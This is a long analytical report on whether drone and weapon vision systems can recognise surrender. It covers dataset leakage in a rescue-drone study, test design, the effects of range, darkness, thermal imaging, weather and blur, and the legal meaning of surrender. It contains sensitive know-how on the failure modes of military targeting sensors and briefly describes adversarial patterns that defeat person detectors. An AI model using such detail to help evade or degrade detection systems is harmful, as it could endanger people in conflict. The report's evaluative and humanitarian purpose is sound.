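One paper illustrates the available footage with eight stills from drone videos on YouTube. The caption describes wounded or dead people, a medical team with a stretcher and soldiers who are hiding, but nobody surrendering. Eight stills are too few to show that footage of surrender is rare, but they suggest that a large collection of combat video might contain few usable examples. People who publish these videos also choose what to show, so even a large collection might not represent what a drone would encounter.

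The two classes are also hard to define. Hinck and colleagues propose treating everyone as protected unless they are actively participating in fighting, yet they also say that soldiers hiding or lying in ambush are not protected. A man lying still behind a wall could be wounded or waiting to shoot. The law also allows attacks on soldiers who are resting or retreating. People labelling the footage would therefore need a more precise rule, and a model trained on their labels would reproduce any legal mistakes in them.

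### The 99 per cent rescue drone

The highest published score for a comparable task comes from a rescue drone that Liu and Szirányi built to respond to people's gestures. Its classifier reached 99.09 per cent accuracy on test data, or about nine mistakes in 987 samples. The test data made up a tenth of the 9,869-sample dataset.

The test conditions were far easier than those on a battlefield. Liu and Szirányi could not fly outdoors at the time, so they simulated field conditions in their laboratory and cropped the video to remove clutter such as tables and chairs. The drone flew about three metres up and two to three metres from the person. Six members of the laboratory, all aged 20 to 30, performed the gestures and later took part in the live test. Liu and Szirányi say the system could work from more than ten metres up with a better camera, but they report no accuracy at that height.

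None of the ten gestures, which included kicking, sitting, walking and making a phone call, was a surrender. Two of them controlled the drone: waving both arms called for help, and waving one arm cancelled the request. An injured soldier who could raise only one arm might therefore come close to signalling "cancel", so an engineer could not simply reuse the rescue classifier to recognise surrender.

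This is the paper that Varga examined in February 2026. He objects that the same people appear in the training and test frames, which is a form of data leakage.

Suppose six men each record 100 frames of surrender and 100 frames of climbing. Five surrender with straight arms. The sixth has a stiff shoulder and surrenders with his elbows bent and his hands beside his ears, so he looks more like the other men climbing than surrendering. A simple program stores the training skeletons and gives each new skeleton the label of the most similar stored one.

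If the tester shuffles all 1,200 frames and sets 120 aside, about 90 of the sixth man's surrender frames will remain in the training data. Nearly every test frame of him will closely match a training frame taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, so the program will score nearly 100 per cent. If the tester instead trains the program on the first five men and tests it on the sixth, the program will label all his surrender frames as climbing.

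Varga infers the leakage from the published results and did not retrain the network on separate people. Liu and Szirányi had six participants but set aside only 10 per cent of the data, while an equal share for one participant would be about 17 per cent. Varga therefore calls it mathematically unavoidable that the same people appear in both the training data and the data set aside. This goes slightly too far, because one person could have supplied just a tenth of the samples, although nothing in the original paper suggests this. In his summary, Varga more cautiously calls the overlap "highly likely".

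The training curves support Varga. Accuracy on the test data kept pace with accuracy on the training data and was sometimes higher, which would be surprising if the people in the test data were not also in the training data. Test accuracy can be slightly higher without leakage, because training software often averages the training score over a period in which the network is still improving. That would not explain why the network did almost perfectly on people with different builds and habits. Three general AI models also flagged possible leakage when Varga showed them the curves, but his prompt had specifically asked them to look for it, so their answers add little evidence.

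A second analysis of the same experiment, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), also considers leakage between participants the most plausible explanation. The true accuracy on strangers remains unknown. It might still be high, but we can't infer that from the 99.09 per cent figure. Leakage is a common fault, and Varga cites a review that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

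### Larger benchmarks

Other researchers have avoided this mistake. Varga points to HaGRID, a public collection of more than a million images of hand gestures in 33 classes. Each person's images appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets. A surrender dataset could follow the same rule, but it would need a different balance of examples. Only 2,164 of HaGRID's images, or about 0.2 per cent, belong to the class for hands that are not making a gesture. Most soldiers a drone films are not surrendering, so a realistic test would need many recordings of people doing other things.

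There are also larger collections of drone video, including UAV-Human, in which many people perform a wide range of actions. The search found no published score for surrender on UAV-Human or any other aerial benchmark. An overall accuracy figure would not show how well a system recognises surrender, because on a benchmark with 100 equally common actions, a system that failed on every example of one action could still score 99 per cent.

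The search also found no published test that measured how well a vision-language model recognises surrender. The tests described earlier dealt with hand joints, stroke patients and thermal scenes. If a model described one photograph of a man with his hands up well, that would not be enough to show how well it recognises surrender, for the same reason that the three Australian images are not enough.

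### What a valid test would need

In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) argues that deliberately leaving surrender recognition out of a military system might deserve legal scrutiny if the technology is achievable. Nardacci, who founded the advocacy group Human Flag Association, suggests several ways to judge whether it is achievable, including whether a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, whether it is fast enough, whether labelled data from representative settings exist, and whether an independent tester can measure its recall and precision. Recall is the share of surrender signals the system detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

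These are sensible criteria, but no public evidence shows that any system meets them, and Nardacci reports no test results that do. A manufacturer with private data might be able to make a stronger case if it let someone else check the results.

A useful test set would include ordinary surrenders and the cases most likely to cause mistakes. The table gives examples, with labels that describe only what the person does.

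| Recording | Correct label | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hands raised, rifle slung across the chest | Surrender signal | The system treats every armed person as hostile |
| Hands behind the head | Surrender signal | The system requires the wrists to be above the head |
| One arm raised, the other injured | Surrender signal | The system requires two raised arms |
| Climbing out of a trench with both hands high | No surrender signal | The system treats any raised hands as surrender |
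| Hiding without moving | No surrender signal | The system treats stillness as surrender |
| Unconscious on the ground | No surrender signal, but protected | The weapon treats the lack of a signal as permission to fire |
| Hands raised, then reaching for a rifle | Surrender signal, then a possible hostile act | The system gives the whole clip one label |

Actors could perform most of these scenes safely, and the tester would know what each actor had been asked to do. But actors following instructions may surrender in more uniform ways than frightened, exhausted or wounded soldiers do. The test would therefore also need real footage, with several trained people labelling each clip independently and an "unclear" option for cases on which they disagreed. The labels should record the visible signal, because annotators cannot see whether the person intends to surrender.

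The test should use different people, places and backgrounds from the training data, as Varga recommends, so that a model cannot succeed by recognising the person or the scene. A test for a weapon should also include unfamiliar uniforms and equipment, and the distances, darkness and cover that soldiers would encounter. An independent organisation should keep the recordings secret until the developers have finalised their software and its decision threshold. Otherwise the developers could keep adjusting the system until it did well on that test.

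The tester should give the system complete video rather than cropped pictures of people. If the person detector misses a surrendering soldier, that should count as a missed surrender. The tester should also count people or encounters instead of frames, because a system that correctly labels 1,000 frames of one man has recognised only one man. Separate results for each kind of signal would show whether a system with a good average failed completely on, say, people with one injured arm.

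With a remotely operated weapon, the result depends on the operator as well as the software's accuracy. A correct warning does not protect a surrendering soldier if it arrives after the operator has fired, or if earlier false alarms have taught the operator to ignore warnings. Researchers could test for this by showing the same clips to two groups of trained operators, giving only one group the software's warnings, and comparing their decisions to fire.

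## Distance, darkness, cover and deliberate interference

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from images of people close to a camera in good light. A soldier surrendering to a drone may be 200 metres away, at night, in smoke or behind a parapet. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the images a system sees in use *domain shift*, and it usually lowers accuracy. Its causes need to be considered separately because they have different remedies. A longer lens, for example, helps with distance but not with smoke. The experiments described below measured how well software finds people and their joints, which a system must do before it can read raised arms from a skeleton, but none of them tested surrender itself.

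### Distance

A camera spreads a fixed number of pixels across its field of view, so a person twice as far away spans half as many. If the image is $N$ pixels wide, the field of view is $\theta$ and the person is at distance $R$, the number of pixels per metre is

$$p=\frac{N}{2R\tan(\theta/2)}$$

At 100 metres, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view covers a scene 115 metres wide, which gives 16.6 pixels per metre. A person 1.8 metres tall is about 30 pixels high, and a 25-centimetre forearm is about 4 pixels long. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a review of datasets for spotting drones, found that 640 by 512 pixels had become the most common size. The table compares a 640-pixel-wide camera with the 1,920-pixel one, both with a 60-degree view.

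| Distance | Person, 1,920 pixels | Forearm, 1,920 pixels | Person, 640 pixels | Forearm, 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 120 | 17 | 40 | 5.5 |
| 50 m | 60 | 8.3 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 100 m | 30 | 4.2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 200 m | 15 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.7 |

These are best cases, because they assume perfect focus and a limb at right angles to the line of sight. At 100 metres, one pixel covers 6 centimetres in the colour image and 18 in the thermal one. A man who moves his hands from behind his head to just above it might raise his wrists by 20 or 30 centimetres, less than two thermal pixels.

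A pose network that takes images 256 pixels high would have to enlarge a 30-pixel figure more than eight times, which adds no detail. Each original pixel would then cover about two cells of the network's heatmap in each direction, so a one-pixel error in the original would move the estimated wrist position by about two cells.

Distance mostly causes missed surrenders. The arms merge with the head or the background, or the person detector fails to find the man. Distance can also cause false detections of surrender if a rifle barrel or a branch beside someone's head is too blurred to tell from an arm.

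A longer lens captures much more detail. With a 10-degree view, the same 1,920-pixel camera gives a forearm 27 pixels at 100 metres. But the scene is then only 17.5 metres wide, so the drone could get a good view of one man's hands and miss the comrade surrendering 20 metres to his left. Flying closer also works, but a drone that is itself the munition attacks by flying into its target. At 20 metres per second, it is five seconds from impact at 100 metres, and two and a half seconds from impact when the forearm reaches 8 pixels through the wider lens.

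The relevant distance is the slant range, the straight-line distance from camera to person. A drone 60 metres up and 80 metres away along the ground is at a slant range of 100 metres. *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, evaluated the range and accuracy of drone software for detecting people, weapons and vehicles, first in simulation and then in the field. A test of surrender recognition would also need to report range, because average accuracy over all distances could hide a complete failure beyond 50 metres.

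The number of pixels covering the person matters more than the camera's total resolution. *Transfer Learning for Keypoint Detection in Low-Resolution Thermal TUG Test Images* (2025) located joints in thermal images of only 80 by 60 pixels. But the ten volunteers were doing a three-metre walking test, so each filled far more of the image than a soldier across a field would.

### Viewing angle

A drone hovering overhead may have plenty of pixels and still get a poor view of raised arms, because they point towards the lens. Suppose the camera looks down at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizontal. A wrist that is $z$ metres higher than the shoulder, and $y$ metres farther from the drone along the ground, appears above the shoulder in the image by roughly

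$$v=p\,(z\cos\varphi+y\sin\varphi)$$

where $p$ is again the number of pixels per metre. The table applies this to a wrist half a metre from the shoulder, at a slant range of 100 metres with the 1,920-pixel camera.

| Camera angle below horizontal | Arm straight up | Arm level, pointing away from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.3 pixels | 0 pixels |
| 30° | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 60° | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 80° | 1.4 | 8.2 |

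When a drone's camera looks down at more than 45 degrees, a level arm pointing away from it reaches higher in the picture than an arm raised straight up. A rule that compares the height of wrists and head in the picture could therefore miss a man with his hands straight up and classify a man aiming a rifle away from the drone as surrendering. Arms held out in a wide V are easier to see, because an arm tilted 45 degrees outwards still shows about 70 per cent of its length from directly overhead.

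Training on pictures taken from above should help the software find joints, but a single image still gives only one number, $v$, for two unknowns, $z$ and $y$. The software therefore has to estimate the arm's direction from limb lengths and the rest of the posture. A depth sensor or a second viewpoint would resolve the ambiguity, as would flying lower and farther off to one side, if the drone has time. A drone that hovers directly above a trench to drop a grenade has close to the worst possible angle for recognising raised hands.

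### Amplifying faint light

At night, a weapon can either amplify the little light available or record heat. If a sensor collects $n$ photons on average, the count varies randomly by about $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is also about $\sqrt{n}$. With a hundredth of the light, that ratio falls to a tenth. Amplification can't improve the ratio because it brightens the noise along with the man. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture if the man or the drone moves.

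Lee, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions*, measured how low light affects pose estimation. Annotators can't mark joints they can't see, so the team used a device that split the light from one lens between two cameras, one of them behind a filter that blocked 99 per cent of the light reaching it. The cameras took a bright and a dark picture of the same people at the same moment. Annotators marked the joints on the bright picture, and the team used those labels for both. The collection has 2,556 pairs showing 14,215 people.

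The dark test pictures fall into three levels, with average pixel values of 3.2, 1.4 and 0.9, compared with about 90 for the bright pictures. The table shows average precision, the pose score explained earlier, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Good light | Dark | Darker | Darkest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pictures only | 68.8 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Dark pictures only | 1.6 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 13.8 |
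| Both | 57.9 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, with dark pictures brightened by software | 63.0 | 38.3 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Purpose-built method | 68.5 | 42.3 | 34.0 | 18.6 |

An estimator trained in good light lost about two thirds of its score at the first level of darkness and nearly all of it at the darkest, so a good daylight score does not predict performance at night. Brightening the pictures beforehand improved the score at the first level but slightly lowered it at the darkest. A more elaborate brightening program tripled the processing time.

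The purpose-built method uses one network for dark and bright pictures, with separate settings for each only in the layers that rescale the network's signals. During training, the network processes a dark picture and a bright one of the same scene, and a penalty pushes its internal patterns for the dark picture towards those for the bright one. In use, it needs only the dark picture. The method recovered a good deal of the score lost to darkness, but even at the first level the score stayed well below that in daylight.

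These scores are also inflated, because the software received the correct box around each person. When it had to find the people itself, the purpose-built method's score fell from 42.3 to 35.6 at the first level and from 18.6 to 11.6 at the last.

A filter used in daytime does not reproduce every feature of night, so Lee and colleagues also took 360 pictures after dark with two ordinary cameras. On these pictures, an estimator trained only on well-lit pictures averaged 15.4, one given plain training on both well-lit and dark pictures averaged 32.2, and the purpose-built method averaged 35.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from including dark pictures in training, and the purpose-built method added three points on these unfamiliar cameras.

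The method needed labels on the dark pictures. A version trained without them scored 5.0 or less at every dark level. Later work has tried to remove this need. *Domain-Adaptive 2D Human Pose Estimation via Dual Teachers in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (2024) presents a method that learns from labelled bright pictures alone and claims competitive results in the dark. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation*, correct the brightness and the fine-grained noise separately. The 2024 method would be especially valuable for surrender, because bright and dark pictures of the same real surrender are unlikely to exist, though actors could stage them.

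### Thermal imaging

A thermal camera needs no light, so darkness alone does not affect it. Most uncooled models record long-wave infrared, which is mainly heat that surfaces emit. Mid-wave cameras also pick up a good deal of reflected sunlight by day, as *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* explains.

A thermal camera may barely record a waved white flag or shirt that any infantryman would understand as a signal. Cloth looks white because of how it reflects visible light. In the long-wave infrared band, white and green cotton at the same temperature look much the same, and thin cloth soon cools or warms to the temperature of the air. A white flag might show up as a cool patch in front of a warm body or a warm patch against a cold sky, but it could also disappear against the ground. Devitt and colleagues similarly point out that a coloured protective emblem may not stand out to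 a pilot using an infrared sensor.

Bare hands usually show up in thermal images because they are warm, while gloves and thick sleeves are closer to the temperature of their surroundings and stand out less. Contrast can also vanish when the ground is as warm as the body, which is called thermal crossover. *TriNetra* (2026), which describes a surveillance system that combines colour and thermal video, lists thermal crossover among the ways thermal images fail, along with blur, poor focus and overloaded sensors.

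*TriNetra* gives the thermal image less weight when it looks unreliable, judging by its contrast, sharpness and agreement with the colour image. The system was tested on mean average precision, which here scores the boxes it draws around people and vehicles, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. With deliberately corrupted thermal images, it scored 43.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 for a fixed mixture of the two images, 29.2 for full use of the thermal image and 25.0 for no use of it. The same approach could help a weapon with both cameras, though more accurate boxes around people would not show where their hands are.

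Pose estimation on thermal images can score very highly. Kuzdeuov and Varol (2025), in *Real-Time Multispectral Human Pose Estimation*, trained a network on both colour and thermal images and reached an average precision of 95.23 on thermal test images. The same network scored 69.89 on COCO, a public photograph collection. The two test sets differ in much more than the sensor, so the higher score is not evidence that limbs are easier to find by their heat. The thermal images came from *OpenThermalPose2*, a collection of images of 170 people doing fitness exercises, sitting and taking part in group activities.

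*UPPET* (Cormier, Specker and Beyerer, 2025) combined four thermal collections so that estimators could be trained on some and tested on others. The estimators did well on pictures from the same source as their training data, but their accuracy dropped significantly on different sensors and scenes. Varga identified a similar problem in the rescue drone study, but here the camera and setting change as well as the person. A result like 95.23 is therefore weak evidence of how well an estimator would work on a new drone over a new battlefield.

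Existing collections also contain few of the pictures that a surrender system would need:

- Cormier, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Thermal Imaging for Robust Human Pose Estimation in Low-Light Vision*, labelled about 26,000 skeletons in paired colour and thermal images taken at night. Of the 7,502 people in the test set, 7,464 were "large" in the image, 38 were "medium" and none was "small". If those categories follow the usual COCO sizes, a man 30 pixels high would be small.
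- *LWIRPOSE* (2024) has more than 2,400 thermal images, of seven actors doing everyday things such as sitting, eating and walking.
- *Identity-Preserved Human Posture Detection in Infrared Thermal Images* uses four labels, for standing, sitting, lying and bending. A man with his hands up would count as standing.

Collecting better pictures would help. Cormier and colleagues also found that training first on ordinary photographs converted to greyscale can improve thermal results, so developers need not rely on thermal images alone.

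Radar can also recover information in the dark. *mmTherm* (2026) combines it with a low-resolution thermal camera to estimate the positions of body joints in three dimensions. For people and activities not in the training data, the estimates were off by an average of 193 millimetres, most of a forearm's length, compared with 225 for a rival method. But much of this error came from misplacing the whole body, which would not change whether the estimate showed the hands above the head.

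### Cover and crowds

Cover can completely hide the parts of the body that signal surrender. If a parapet hides a man's legs, the system may still detect both hands, but a branch or a comrade in front of one wrist can make a rule that requires both hands fail. Many pose networks will still estimate the hidden wrist's position from the visible parts of the body. They were trained on people whose arms mostly hang down or reach forward, so the estimate could well place a raised hand at the man's side. A low confidence score may show that the estimate is unreliable, but this helps only if the next program uses the score.

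The usual benchmarks partly hide this problem because unmarked joints do not count towards the pose score. In the four thermal collections, annotators marked an average of 12.2 out of 15 possible joints per person, according to *UPPET Dataset*.

In a crowd, the software may also join one man's arm to another man's body. Suppose three soldiers climb out of a dugout together and the middle one still holds a rifle. If the software assigns his neighbour's raised arm to him, he may appear to be surrendering while the neighbour does not. Crowding lowers pose accuracy in daylight, but there is hardly any evidence about its effect at night. Of the paired images that Cormier and colleagues used for testing, 3,049 were classed as easy for crowding, 405 as medium and only eight as hard. Those eight contained 22 people, too few for a useful error rate.

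A hand hidden in one frame may come into view a second later, and a drone can move sideways to see around a wall. These extra views don't help much if the classifier treats a hidden hand as a lowered one.

### Fog, smoke and snow

Fog scatters light out of the line between a person and the camera and adds a grey glow of its own. Researchers often describe this with the Koschmieder model:

$$I=Jt+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

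Here $J$ is the brightness the object would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $I$ is what the camera records, and $t$ is the share of light that gets through over distance $d$. The constant $\beta$ is larger in denser fog. If visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the light gets through, a man at half that distance keeps about 22 per cent of his contrast. The outline of his torso may stay visible while his hands fade into the background.

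The formula also lets researchers add fog to clear pictures, which takes little work and leaves the original labels intact. But real fog, and especially smoke, drifts across the scene in patches. Test sets of real bad weather tend to be small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one with 101 foggy images. Another, DAWN, contains traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a 2026 study, comes closer to the situation of a weapon in weather it was not trained for. It trained several detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes without further training. The designs differed markedly. A detector called DETR came last on the study's index of robustness, with 0.69. Detectors from the YOLO family had confidence scores that matched their actual accuracy most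 closely. This match matters for a firing decision because a threshold chosen in clear weather is safe only if a score of 0.8 reflects roughly the same accuracy in snow.

More varied training helps in fog, as it does in the dark. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared three sizes of YOLO detector trained with different shares of foggy pictures. The detectors trained only on clear pictures had the lowest average scores, and their results varied most with the density of the fog. Using software to remove fog from the pictures before detection improved scores, but did not restore them to the clear-weather level. The targets were drones and the fog was artificial, so the study is better evidence that varied training helps than of how much it helps.

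Thermal cameras often work better than colour ones in light smoke, because small particles block less long-wave infrared than visible light. Dense fog still weakens the infrared, and armies have smoke designed to block it. In snow, the cold ground makes a warm body stand out, but falling flakes hide parts of it and wet clothing cools its surface. A man raising his gloved hands in a snowstorm could appear in the image as a warm face above a faint shape.

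### Filtered images

Some studies simulate bad conditions by processing ordinary photographs, and their results can look more encouraging than they should. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) started with KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with labelled soldiers, tanks, artillery and other military objects. They made four versions of the set and trained a separate detector on each.

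| Version | How they made it | mAP at 50 per cent overlap | Share of objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removed the colour | 0.603 | 0.671 |
| "Thermal" | Recoloured the greyscale image with a heat palette | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| "Night vision" | Brightened the image and tinted it green | 0.701 | 0.662 |
| "ObscuraVision" | Added mild blur, fog and contrast changes | 0.694 | 0.555 |

The "thermal" images contain no information about heat. The filter makes bright areas look hot, so a white flag would glow, whereas a real thermal camera might barely show it. The "night vision" images also start from a well-lit photograph, without the noise that reduced performance so much in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. It is therefore unsurprising that the detector scored higher on them than on plain greyscale.

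The "thermal" and greyscale versions hold almost the same information, so the gap between their scores probably comes from contrast adjustments or chance in training. The blurred and foggy version has the second-highest mAP but the lowest share of objects found. The results are better read as a test of object detection, not posture recognition, under four photographic filters, although Shuvo and colleagues present them as evidence of reliability across conditions.

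### Motion blur and video compression

A camera that moves while its shutter is open blurs the picture. If a drone's camera turns at 10 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, objects 100 metres away are blurred across about 17 centimetres, or two thirds of the length of a forearm. Zooming in does not help, because it enlarges the arm and the blur equally. A stabilised mount or a shorter exposure reduces the blur, but a shorter exposure also admits less light, so blur and darkness are hardest to deal with together. A man waving his hand at two metres per second moves it only 2 centimetres during the same exposure, so at long range the drone's own movement is likely to be the bigger problem.

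Compression affects the two kinds of weapon differently. To send video over a radio link, the drone typically divides each frame into blocks, discards fine detail and transmits mainly the changes from one frame to the next. A common block is 16 by 16 pixels, which with the wide lens covers an area nearly a metre across at a distance of 100 metres. A man's head and both his raised hands could fall within one or two blocks. When the link is weak, the picture may also freeze, so that a remote operator sees the man as he was before he raised his hands.

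Software on the drone can work on the images before compression, so on this one point an autonomous weapon may have better evidence than the human operator of a remote one. The same software could help the operator by sending a short warning or a sharp still picture of the man when the link can't carry good video. Running the software at the operator's end would lose that advantage and, if it was trained on clean footage, add another domain shift.

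### Misleading patterns and light

Researchers have shown that people can deliberately defeat the software. Some person detectors miss a person wearing or carrying certain printed patterns, although a human observer sees him perfectly well. Researchers have also altered digital images slightly so that a pose estimator puts joints in the wrong place. Strong light can overload part of a sensor, and projected light can change the apparent pattern on a surface.

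If a pattern hides a soldier from the person detector, the software cannot recognise his surrender. If the pattern instead makes the software detect raised hands where there are none, it will falsely report a surrender. A remote operator who looks at the video could catch this error, but an autonomous weapon would need some other check.

These effects generally weaken outside the laboratory. A researcher who edits a digital image controls every pixel, but a printed pattern has to work despite folds in the cloth, changing light and different angles. Patterns designed against one detector may also fail against another. Distance weakens the effects further, because at 100 metres a shirt front half a metre wide covers about 8 pixels in the wide colour image, leaving little room for a detailed pattern. In a long-wave thermal image, printed colours may disappear for the same reason the white flag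 does. An effect demonstrated at five metres in a corridor is weak evidence about a drone across a field, though it is more relevant to the last seconds of an attack.

Developers can train the system on manipulated images, compare several sensors and look for results that change implausibly between frames. Hinck and colleagues ask for this kind of protection in their proposal, but a defence against known patterns may not stop new ones. An enemy learns from each attack, and Devitt and colleagues point out that algorithms are hard to keep up to date as the environment changes.

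Ordinary camouflage may be a bigger problem for surrender than any of these tricks. It is lawful, cheap and meant to work at a distance, against people as well as software. Netting breaks up a soldier's outline, and an insulating cloak hides his heat. If he decides to surrender, the same materials can hide his raised arms from a drone overhead. He may have to throw off the cloak and step into the open before anyone could reasonably be expected to recognise his surrender, and for those few seconds he is easier to identify as a target than as someone surrendering.

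## What a gesture does and does not show about intention

Suppose now that the drone above the trench has a clear view in good light, and its software has placed every joint correctly. The soldier's wrists are well above his head in all 25 frames. This establishes where his arms are, but the law protects him only if he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and a soldier who plans to shoot whoever comes to collect him could hold his arms the same way.

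### Three intentions

Sparrow analyses surrender as three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control. He intends to signal this so that the enemy perceives it. He also intends to make the signal so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable.

The more clearly a man signals surrender, the stronger the case that he "should be recognized" as surrendering under Article 41. If he has decided to give up but sits at the bottom of the trench waiting to be found, he has signalled nothing. If he briefly lifts one hand above the parapet, he has tried to signal, but an enemy who missed it would hardly be negligent. If he drops his rifle, climbs into the open and holds up both hands, he has done all he can to leave the enemy without an excuse.

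Sparrow needs the third intention because he thinks surrender is partly "performative", a term he takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A performative statement carries out an act instead of describing one. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. In the same way, a soldier surrenders by raising his hands, as long as certain conditions hold. For Sparrow, the most obvious condition is that the soldier genuinely means to stop fighting. He then ceases to be a legitimate target, although his strength and position have not changed.

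Surrender depends on what a person intends, so recognising it is a different kind of problem from recognising a tank. Sparrow argues that evolution has made people very good at working out one another's intentions and that this ability will be extremely hard to match in machines. His remarks in 2015 about how poorly computers recognise objects have dated. His point about intention has held up better, because a sharper image of a man's arms still doesn't show what he intends.

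A soldier might throw up his hands in panic as the drone dives. Fear alone doesn't make this any less of a surrender, since a man can decide to give up because he is terrified. The case is harder if his arms fly up by reflex, without any decision, and a second later he could not say whether he had meant to give up. He had none of the three intentions, so on a strict reading of Sparrow's account he has not surrendered. But to an operator watching him, the gesture would look the same as a real surrender. Buchan's legal test starts from a positive act and what the other side could reasonably discern, and on that test the operator should hold fire.

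Austin's own account of promises fits the legal test better than Sparrow's condition does. Austin held that an insincere promise is still a promise, though one given in bad faith. If surrender works the same way, the signal takes effect when the soldier makes it, and his state of mind matters later, in judging whether he abused it.

Sources also disagree about whether a soldier can surrender unilaterally. The ICRC describes surrender as always unconditional because it does not depend on an agreement between the two sides. According to DCAF, the US *Law of War Manual* adds that the other side must be able to accept it. Suppose an anti-aircraft crew fires at one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft can't land and take prisoners, so by the manual's reasoning the crew is not yet hors de combat. DCAF objects that Article 41 contains no such condition.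 For a drone with no friendly troops nearby, this disagreement could matter more than any error in pose estimation, because an operator who followed the manual might recognise the raised hands correctly and still consider the soldier a lawful target.

### Surrender without raised hands

Soldiers in different settings have different ways of surrendering, and many of these do not involve the arms at all.

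| Setting | Signals | What a system would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Laying down weapons and raising the hands; shouting; walking slowly with hands behind the head; lying down or crawling unarmed | Posture, weapon, pace, voice |
| Tank crew | Turning the main gun away, opening the hatches, getting out and standing on or beside the tank | Direction of the turret, open hatches, people outside |
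| Submarine | A message by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag while the crew goes on deck or into boats | Sound, flag, people on deck |
| Ship | Ceasing fire, lowering the flag, stopping the engines, leaving the guns; at night, switching on all the lights | Movement, flags, lights, position of the crew |
| Aircraft | Disputed: waggling the wings, opening the cockpit, a radio message, jettisoning weapons, lowering the landing gear | Flight path, radio, state of the aircraft |

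Sparrow thinks that machines could plausibly recognise surrender signals from tanks, submarines and ships. A turret that points backwards is a large, rigid object in an unusual position, and machines already read naval flags and lights reasonably well. He considers infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle the hardest case. Infantry can also surrender in ways that no camera can record. If a man shouts from behind a wall that he surrenders, a soldier 20 metres away may hear him clearly when a drone cannot.

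The naval signals come partly from the war crimes trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who commanded a German raider in the Second World War. A British captain and a former German vice-admiral gave evidence about how ships surrender. According to the trial report reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, they agreed on the essentials: the ship stops its engines and answers any signal, and the crew leaves the guns and takes to the lifeboats. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that stopping and switching on the navigation, masthead and deck lights was an unequivocal surrender. He also told the court that it could convict even if the raider had received no signal, provided the accused had deliberately or recklessly prevented the ship from sending one. The equivalent on land might be an attack planned so that nobody under it could make a signal the weapon could detect.

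Sources disagree about how an aircraft can surrender. The ICRC's 1987 commentary calls it "generally accepted" that a crew does so by waggling the wings while opening the cockpit, if possible. Sparrow finds no widely agreed method, and DCAF finds no universal standard. DCAF suggests that a pilot do everything possible, including radioing his intention, jettisoning his weapons and lowering the landing gear. In the ICRC commentary, lowered landing gear means only that the pilot intends to obey an order to land. The commentary cites two legal writers for the wing signal, not a record of what pilots have done, so Sparrow and DCAF seem closer to the truth about practice. An engineer could train software to detect waggling wings, but a pilot trying to surrender might not know the signal.

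Wounded people may be unable to signal, and those who cannot defend themselves do not need to. Suppose one soldier in the trench has two broken arms and cannot stand. He is probably hors de combat already, so raised hands are the wrong test of his status. His comrade has injured both shoulders but can still walk and hold a pistol, so he may need to surrender by some other act, such as dropping the pistol and walking slowly into the open. Both men's arms hang the same way, so pose estimation of the arms alone would not distinguish them.

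The ICRC commentary presumes that airmen who parachute from a stricken aircraft intend to surrender. Here the situation is evidence of their intention before they make any gesture.

### How far signals vary between cultures and armed groups

Sparrow says that the actions that signal surrender vary between countries, citing the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, but he gives no example of a gesture that means surrender in one country and something else in another. The search for this report found no study that compared surrender gestures between cultures or armed groups.

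The best-documented national difference concerns the white flag, which some military manuals treat as surrender and others as a request to talk. Differences between tank crews, sailors and infantry are also well established, but they come more from equipment than culture. The evidence suggests that countries agree more about raised hands. In *Korbely v. Hungary*, a 2008 judgment that DCAF reproduces in part, the European Court of Human Rights said international legal opinion widely accepted that a person who wants to surrender must lay down his arms and raise his hands or, at the very least, raise his hands. The Court thought it reasonable to assume that this was already true in 1956.

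Agreement among lawyers does not show what exhausted conscripts do when a drone finds them. Nor do manuals, which record what armies teach, and many armed groups may have no manual. Some fighters may well kneel, hold up a shirt or take off their body armour, but nobody appears to have counted how many do. Posture also depends on the captor's orders. DCAF advises soldiers accepting a surrender to tell people to approach slowly, and in some places to lie down or stand against a wall, so men from the same unit could adopt different postures.

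Researchers could measure fairly cheaply how culture affects the way people signal surrender and interpret it. They could ask serving soldiers and former fighters from several countries to act out a surrender without seeing an example first, then ask people from the other countries what each clip meant. Until someone does this, a system that guessed a man's nationality and looked for a matching gesture would rest on the untested assumption that surrender gestures differ by nationality.

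### Raised hands without surrender

The search also found no data on how often soldiers raise their hands for other reasons. The comparisons in the table are therefore based on reasoning about how people move, without experimental support.

| Movement | What looks like surrender | What could tell it apart | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a grenade | An arm above the head | The arm swings forward within about a second; the hand holds something | A man who freezes with the grenade in his hand |
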